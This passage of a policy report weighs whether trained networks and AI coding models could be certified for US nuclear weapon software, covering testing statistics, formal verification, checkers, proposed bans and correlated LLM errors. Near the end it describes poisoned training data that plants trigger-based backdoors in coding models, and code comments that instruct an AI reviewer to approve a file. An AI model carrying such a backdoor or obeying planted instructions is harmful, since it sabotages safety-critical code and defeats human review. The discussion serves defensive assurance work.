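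Each trial must also cover the same unit as the Department of the Air Force limit being tested. The navigation limit applies per missile, so one trial is a whole flight, not one image. The prearming limit applies to an aircraft's entire service life. If a network made 1 million prearming decisions in that time, its error rate per decision would have to be below 1 in 1 trillion, and testers would need 3 trillion decisions without an error to show that it was.

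The main obstacle, at least for small networks, is finding 3 trillion inputs that represent real use, rather than computing power. A network with 13,000 parameters needs roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations per run, so 3 trillion runs take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics processor that sustained 10 trillion operations per second could finish in a little over two hours.

Testing could therefore plausibly support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 10,000. For stricter limits, testers would depend heavily on simulation, and the simulator's errors would start to matter. Testers cannot use a simulator that seriously misrepresents 1 flight in 10,000 to show that a network fails on fewer than 1 in 1 million.

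The department asks designers to show compliance through a calculated probability, which need not rest on testing alone. Designers can therefore multiply the failure rates of independent protections, as they do with two stronglinks. If a network were one of those protections, designers would need to show that it met a less strict limit than the one for the whole system.

### Why representative trials are hard to get

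The Department of the Air Force requires an NSCCA team to use data that accurately represent operational use, including the environments in the stockpile-to-target sequence. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the team would have no record of modern missions.

Exercises and flight tests provide some evidence. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes an instruction for operational tests from the US command responsible for nuclear forces. These tests run from the transmission of an order to the release of a weapon, and the services use them to estimate the reliability and accuracy of their weapon systems. But even if a service could fly 10 suitable tests of the missile's network each year, 3,000 tests would take 300 years.

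Images from one flight share the same weather, camera and sunlight, so they are not independent trials. Suppose a network fails mainly in fog, and testers collect 3,000 images from 30 flights, none of which encountered fog. The sample is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not the 0.1% testers would get by counting each image as a trial.

A real mission could also look different from every test. Earlier explosions might have destroyed the landmarks the network learned to recognize, or filled the air with smoke. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists gaps in training data among the technical causes of nuclear risk from AI.

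CNA's list also includes action by an adversary, which the 3/*n* formula cannot cover. Even if a pattern that fools the network occurs naturally only once in a billion flights, an enemy who finds it can paint it on a roof and fool every missile that flies over.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a given property, rather than testing it on a sample of inputs. Engineers state the property, such as "for every input in this range, the score stays below 0.5". A verification program proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

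A tiny network shows how the method works. Its input *x* is between 0 and 1, and it calculates two internal values, *a* and *b*, that both equal *x*. Its output is *a* − *b*, which is always 0. A simple verifier tracks only the range of each value. Because *a* and *b* can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, it can only place the output between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and more splits narrow it further. A better verifier also tracks how *a* and *b* depend on *x*, which gives the exact answer without any splitting.

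Kaulen and colleagues report that the best programs now combine these two techniques and run them on graphics processors. Seven programs completed the 2025 competition. The test networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, and several had uses close to those in a weapon system.

| Network's task | Parameters | What the programs tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Choose turns that keep aircraft from colliding | 13,000 | Ten properties of its advice, over ranges of five flight measurements |
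| Predict when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays within bounds when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40% |
| Certify that a controller keeps a machine in safe states | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds for every state in a bounded region |
| Recognize indoor objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The answer stays the same when the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres |
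| Classify general photographs | 138 million | The answer stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082, with no recorded wrong answers. The organizers gave 100 points to the best program on each of 16 sets of problems and scored the others relative to it, so α,β-CROWN's score of 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 does not mean that it solved 98% of the problems.

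Under the strictest scoring, three other programs gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. SobolBox gave 55 of these, and its developer acknowledges that its positive results are not proofs. When the organizers allowed a margin of one millionth for rounding, they accepted more counterexamples, and the total rose to 495 across five programs. Without SobolBox, the total rose from 7 to 58.

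An NSCCA team therefore could not accept a verifier's result without checking it. It could run two verifiers that use different methods, or require a written proof that a much simpler program could check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, which the organizers describe as a longer-term goal. They also call neural network verification "an open problem".

Whether engineers could verify the missile's network would depend largely on what they wanted to prove. They could state precisely that the network must withhold approval whenever the inertial position is more than 5 kilometres from the planned path. Because that rule involves a few numbers with a clear meaning, a verifier might well prove it for a small network. The proof would also partly solve the tracing problem, since reviewers could link a written requirement to a theorem about the whole network.

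The requirement that the network recognize the right coastline would be harder to state, because nobody has a formula for which of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ images show it. Verifiers usually take a real image and prove that small changes to it do not change the answer. Such a proof gives little assurance about a new image taken from a different height or in a different season. Camera movements of 0.01 millimetres are also far smaller than the movements of a cruise missile.

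A proof about one decision may not cover a whole flight either, because small errors can accumulate as the network steers. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, in which programs examine a network together with the machine it controls. Four programs took part in 2026, on 12 sets of problems.

Verifying small networks is becoming part of ordinary engineering. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how users of its commercial software can apply the winning program to the collision-avoidance networks. MathWorks added this feature in its first release of 2026. Wooding's (2026) *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* scheduled the next verification competition for July 24 and 25 in Lisbon.

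### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, could help an NSCCA team decide what to examine. If researchers found that the missile's network relied on snow cover more than on the shape of the coast, the team could test it on summer images. If researchers found units that responded only to an odd geometric pattern, the team could investigate possible sabotage.

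For now, interpretability is more useful for finding flaws in a network than for certifying that there are none. A search that finds nothing suspicious does not prove that the network does "nothing else", and an explanation can be accurate for nearly all images but wrong for the rare one that matters. To meet the rule on intelligible source code, the team would need a complete explanation of the network's behaviour and a way to show that the explanation was correct.

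### Putting a simple checker after the network

Designers could avoid many of these problems by giving the network a smaller job. Suppose the network only estimates the missile's position from camera images, and a short conventional program, the checker, decides whether to approve the path. The checker gets a second, independent position from the inertial system. If the two positions are more than 3 kilometres apart, it withholds approval. Otherwise, it predicts where the weapon will land and sends the validation signal only if that point is inside the target's boundaries.

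Reviewers could trace each requirement to a few lines of the checker's code, and only the checker could send the signal. The Department of the Air Force suggests a similar arrangement in its example of the "keep alive" device, where a small, single-purpose part limits the harm a complicated computer can do.

The checker also limits the network's errors without anyone having to understand them. If the inertial position is wrong by at most 2 kilometres, any position the checker accepts is wrong by at most 3 + 2 = 5 kilometres. This holds even if a saboteur trained the network.

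Whether that is good enough depends on the target. If the weapon must land within 1 kilometre, an error of 4 kilometres is dangerous, but the checker could accept it. A checker is most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Designers could tighten this check with a more accurate inertial system, but at some point that system would be accurate enough to guide the missile alone, and they would no longer need the network.

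Multiplying the network's failure rate by the checker's gives the combined rate only if the checker's rate applies to the errors this network really makes. For example, if the network is dangerously wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, the combined rate is 1 in 1 million. But a checker that catches almost every random error may still miss most of the network's, because a trained network's mistakes can look plausible. Testers would have to measure the checker on those mistakes, which may be too rare to provide a good sample.

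Checkers work less well against omissions. If a network meant to detect dangerous faults fails to report one, the checker has no message to examine, so designers would still need other sensors that could trigger safing.

A strict checker will also reject some correct positions and stop authorized attacks, so it makes the weapon safer at some cost in reliability.

### Exclusion, a ban or bounded use

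The argument that current rules already exclude trained networks from nuclear critical software rests mainly on the manuals' wording. Software must meet every requirement unless officials approve a deviation, so doubts about whether a network can meet the tracing and "nothing else" requirements count against it.

In Inside Defense's *DOD eyes machine learning artificial intelligence nuclear C3 enterprise*, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the director of the military's centre for nuclear command and control systems, made the broader claim that algorithms would not be able to make decisions or execute the nuclear mission. TWZ's *This is how the military wants AI to help control America's nuclear* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials similarly said a machine alone would never be in a position to decide on nuclear use. Neither assurance clearly covers a network that validates a missile's path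 after people have ordered the attack and launched the missile.

An older argument for exclusion, made in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), was that machine-learning tools were too immature to operate without human control in high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations. The paper cited weaknesses such as poisoned training data. That argument could weaken as the tools improve, but it would still be necessary to show what each particular network will do.

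Supporters of an explicit ban can point out that the exclusion of trained networks is only inferred from the current rules. A lenient reviewer might accept the whole network as one "unit", officials can grant deviations, and the next edition of the software manual could change the rules. Congress could remove that discretion, and the Gillibrand and Schiff bills of 2026 would restrict some nuclear uses of AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites an earlier proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023.

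None of these simply bans trained components. Gillibrand's ban on using AI to execute a detonation might cover the missile's network, depending on what "execute" means, because the weapon must not detonate without navigation validation. A ban on all trained parameters in nuclear critical software would be clearer but also broader, since it would prohibit a network that could only trigger safing.

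The main objection to a broad ban is that AI could improve nuclear weapons surety. Lin expects that it could, and CNA names surety as one of four areas in which AI could reduce nuclear risks. For example, a fault detector might prevent an accident by noticing a dangerous electrical pattern before any conventional sensor does.

Lin also doubts that countries could verify an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear forces, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. This objection is much weaker against a domestic ban, because an American NSCCA team already examines the source code and rebuilds the program, and it could easily recognize a large table of trained parameters.

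Lin comes closest to accepting bounded use. He argues that countries can manage the risks by limiting their own use of AI, though he does not discuss certification under the Air Force's manuals. In his view, the safer applications have low stakes, commercial counterparts, time for human review, clear standards for evaluation, and ways to isolate a failure and reduce its harm. A network that estimates position, with a checker testing its output, would meet some of these criteria, because engineers can measure its errors and the checker can isolate them. But the stakes are high, and nobody can review the network's answer after launch.

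The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also recommends controls rather than a general ban. The memo, by a policy fellow, proposes that defence and energy officials create a common method for assessing AI in nuclear command and control and in stockpile maintenance. Evaluators would measure how often a system gives false answers under realistic conditions, test it with tired or distracted operators, and simulate attacks on it. The memo also recommends adding two Defense Department bodies with AI expertise to the Nuclear Weapons Council.

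Such tests would be useful for a position estimator with a limit of 1 in 1,000. For the statistical reasons above, they could not by themselves support a limit of 1 in 1 million. A framework based on measured performance would therefore need to keep the Air Force's requirement for independent protections.

Limited use of a trained network seems defensible when the network supplies information, a conventional program can limit the harm from any answer it gives, and the remaining failure rate is high enough to measure by testing. The case is much weaker if the network itself issues a Critical Signal, because officials would have to grant deviations from the rules that let an independent team understand the software. A ban on that use alone would rule out little of value, except perhaps networks that only trigger safing.

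## AI tools that write or check certified software

A programme office could keep trained networks out of a weapon system and still rely on AI, because a language model can write or review conventional code. Suppose a contractor asks a coding model to write the C routine that sends a bomber's prearm signal. If engineers accept the routine and install only that, the aircraft contains no trained parameters. Reviewers then have no network to interpret, but they still have to decide how far to trust the code and any AI that checked it.

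### Rules for generated code

The level of checking depends on what the software can do to a Critical Signal, not on who or what wrote it, so a prearm routine written by a coding model would need an NSCCA. The Department of the Air Force applies its requirements to all source code, "even auto-generated code", and expects the independent team to find the code intelligible and easy to audit. The coding model itself would probably not need certification, because it handles no weapon data and has no connection to the weapon.

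NASA had a similar problem with older code generators, which turned engineers' models of a system into flight software. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* (Denney and Fischer, 2009) explains that these generators were typically not qualified, so engineers still had to test and certify their output in full.

A coding model can write clear code with sensible names, but much faster than auditors can read it. Two other rules help limit the amount of code. Developers must trace safety requirements down to individual functions, and they may not leave unused code in the program.

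Coding models tend to call ready-made libraries. The Department of the Air Force allows open-source and commercial software only if the source code is available and the developer has reviewed all of it to the level that certification requires. Only some operating systems are exempt. A contractor therefore could not use a library that a model suggested without first reviewing its source code.

### Mature tools and blind buys

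The Department of the Air Force does not certify compilers or test software. It asks that tools be mature and come from a reputable source, and its safety branch can disqualify tools or vendors based on threat data. For tools that translate source code into machine code, developers must also prevent the supplier from planting malicious code, for example by not revealing to the supplier what the tool is for.

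Many coding models are hosted, meaning they run on the supplier's computers and users send requests over a network. The table compares a hosted model with a frozen copy on the contractor's or verification team's own computers. The verdicts in the table are inferences.

| Paragraph | Rule | Hosted model | Frozen local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.3.1 | Source code is intelligible and easy to audit | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |
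| 8.2.10 | Tools are mature and come from a reputable source | Maturity is doubtful if the supplier keeps replacing the model | Easier to meet, because one version can build up a record |
| 8.2.11 | The supplier of a translation tool cannot plant malicious code | Does not literally apply, but requests could reveal the purpose | Does not literally apply, but an ordinary download could hide the purpose |
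| 4.6.9 | The NSCCA team keeps its verification tools under secure version control | Seems to fail | Could meet it |
| 4.6.11 | The NSCCA team does not share its methods with the developer | Depends on what the supplier does with requests | Could meet it |

The rule on translation tools covers compilers, which turn source code into machine code, but its wording leaves out coding models because they turn English into source code. Yet a hosted model gives its supplier a better opportunity for sabotage than a compiler does. A contractor can buy a compiler anonymously and run it on an isolated computer. With a hosted model, any request for a "prearm" routine reveals what the code is for, and someone at the supplier could alter the answers for that customer alone.

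The final bit-for-bit comparison would not catch such an alteration. If the coding model put the malicious instruction in the source code, the rebuilt file and the delivered file would both contain it, so they would match. The team would have to find it by reading, testing or analysing the source.

A hosted model could also leak the team's methods. Former team members must wait at least three years before joining the developer's side, but if the supplier trained its next model on the team's requests, the developer could start using that model the same month.

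### When both sides use the same model

The NSCCA team must be independent of the developer. Even if the two are different companies, they could both buy access to the same coding model, which would then both write the prearm routine and search it for flaws.

The department does not clearly forbid this. It wants both organizations to use the same development tools, obtained separately, presumably so that their rebuilt files match. Verification tools need "independent development and acquisition", but two separate purchases of the same product might satisfy that wording. The safety branch must agree that the team is independent, so it could object.

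A second check that uses the same model as the first helps much less if it misses the same things. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 AI-written programs that an automated solver had proved vulnerable and asked each model to review its own code. The models caught 70 and missed 19. Another reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would miss only about 4 of those 19, while a rerun of the same model could miss most of them.

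*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on independent errors among human programmers. It tested an approach to reliability in which separate programmers write several versions of a program and a majority vote decides the output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

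The programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about 10 times as many inputs as independent errors would produce. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers.

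Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said that voting could still be useful. Supporters of voting criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of inaccuracies.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

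Most failures came from a mistake in geometry. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too big. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several coding tools, so changing the language or the tool did not reliably remove it.

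Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is especially good at overriding a single bad program. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the group share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting among several versions of a program remains when their errors are not independent. Across 224 programming problems and 12 mostly small or older models, voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, the figure fell below 30%. The versions were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed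 values. This is a concern for nuclear weapons, where unusual conditions matter most.

Buying the reviewer's model from another company reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

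*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. The average correlation among three companies' models was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This difference between models and people may not hold for software, because the students in the 1986 experiment also made many of the same mistakes as each other.

In the closest test of the NSCCA case, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The experiment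 was small, and some of its records lack the models' original output.

The evidence is strong enough to justify a rule against using the same model to write and check software. The rule would be easy to follow, since several companies sell capable models. But using different models would not make the checking independent of the writing, so the team would still need methods that do not rely on a language model's judgement.

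### Poisoned training data

An NSCCA is done partly to find sabotage, and a saboteur could attack a coding model long before any contractor uses it. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can add harmful examples to that text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that it took nearly the same number of poisoned examples to poison models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The poisoned share of the training data needed for the largest models was therefore only about a twentieth of the share needed for the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to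 control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Some of the experiments used a denial-of-service backdoor, which only makes a model useless when the trigger appears. Getting a model to write subtle sabotage in C is harder, because the malicious code must work, look harmless and go undetected in an expert search. The experiments do not establish that anyone can do this.

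Backdoors, however, weaken the protection that blind buys offer. A blind buy protects a customer because the supplier does not know whom to target. A backdoor can work without that knowledge if its trigger is a term that appears mainly in the targeted kind of software. The model could behave normally for everyone else, so a good reputation and years on the market would be poor evidence that it was safe for this customer.

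If the developer and the NSCCA team used the same poisoned model, it might insert a flaw when writing the code and then overlook it during the review. A saboteur could also attack the reviewing model directly. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that code can contain written instructions that manipulate an AI reviewer. For example, a comment might tell the reviewer to approve the file. The team could remove comments before the review, but an attacker could hide text elsewhere, such as in variable names.

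### Using AI for stricter checks

*The End of Code Review* nevertheless argues that AI agents supersede human inspection. It recommends approving a change only when several agents, preferably based on different models, agree. The measured error rates do not support assigning an NSCCA to such a group. Even the mixed pair of reviewers in Song's experiment missed more than 40% of the planted errors, and requiring agreement does not help when every agent misses the same error.

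The case for adding AI to the human team is much stronger. The 70 vulnerable programs that models recognized in *Broken by Default* are useful finds, and people can confirm each one. Newer models will probably find more. The main drawback is false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code when they compare it with written requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

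AI could also make it affordable to write a program several times. An NSCCA team could have different models write separate versions of the prearm logic from the original requirements, run them beside the contractor's version on millions of inputs, and investigate every disagreement. None of the extra versions would go into the aircraft. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 AI-written programs never failed, so some versions could be good enough to expose errors in the others. The comparison would miss any mistake that all the versions shared.

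The most promising use is machine-checked proof. An engineer states a requirement in a precise logical language, and the AI writes a proof that the program meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, then tests every step by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. AI systems can now write long proofs of this kind, which used to take specialists so much time that few projects could pay for the work.

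Proof avoids much of the problem of shared errors because the program that checks the proof is not a language model. Even if the contractor and the NSCCA team used the same poisoned model, the checker would still reject an invalid step. The team would still have to trust the checker, so it should get its own copy from the original source.

The requirement for the prearm routine might be that it never sends the signal unless an operator has given consent and not withdrawn it. A proof would cover every possible input, including every date. If a saboteur had added an instruction to send the signal without consent on one particular day, no valid proof could exist.

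| Requirement | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Two human affirmations before launch or release | The program cannot reach the final command without both inputs | Whether people really operated the controls |
| Checks before a Critical Signal | The routine sends the signal only in permitted states | Whether a sensor reported the state correctly |
| Erasing the prearm pattern | The source code overwrites every copy it made | Whether the compiler removed the overwriting step as unnecessary |
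| Cancelling signals when consent ends | Cancellation always happens within a fixed number of steps | How long the steps take on the real processor |
| Command patterns that tolerate two flipped bits | No two-bit error turns one valid command into another | Errors that flip more bits |
| No deadlock, unlimited recursion or uninitialized variables | The source code is free of these faults on every run | Hardware faults |
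| A chip's programming file matches its design | The two describe the same logic | Manufacturing defects |

Some of these properties are easy to check without AI. For example, a 32-bit command has only 496 possible two-bit errors, so a short program can try them all. AI would help more with properties that depend on many parts of a program, such as cancellation. Every change to nuclear critical software also needs fresh analysis, and AI could repair the proofs after each update.

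Proofs could help show that software performs its authorized functions "and nothing else", a requirement that a trained network seems unable to meet. The prearm routine has only a few possible outputs, so engineers could state exactly when it may produce each one. Doing this for a whole aircraft's software would be much harder, which is another reason to keep nuclear critical code small and separate.

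The department counts analysis as a form of verification, so the team could submit a proof as evidence. The team would still have to run the software. The department considers this more likely than analysis or inspection to reveal abnormal behaviour, especially in complex systems.

The weakest point would be the formal statement of each requirement. If a model misread "the smallest circle that contains three points" as "the circle through three points", it could write the wrong statement, a program to match, and a valid proof. If the NSCCA team then used the same model to write a separate statement, the error might recur. People on the team should write the statements from the original requirements, or at least check each one closely. They would have time to do this properly because a statement may be only a page long when the program runs to thousands of lines.
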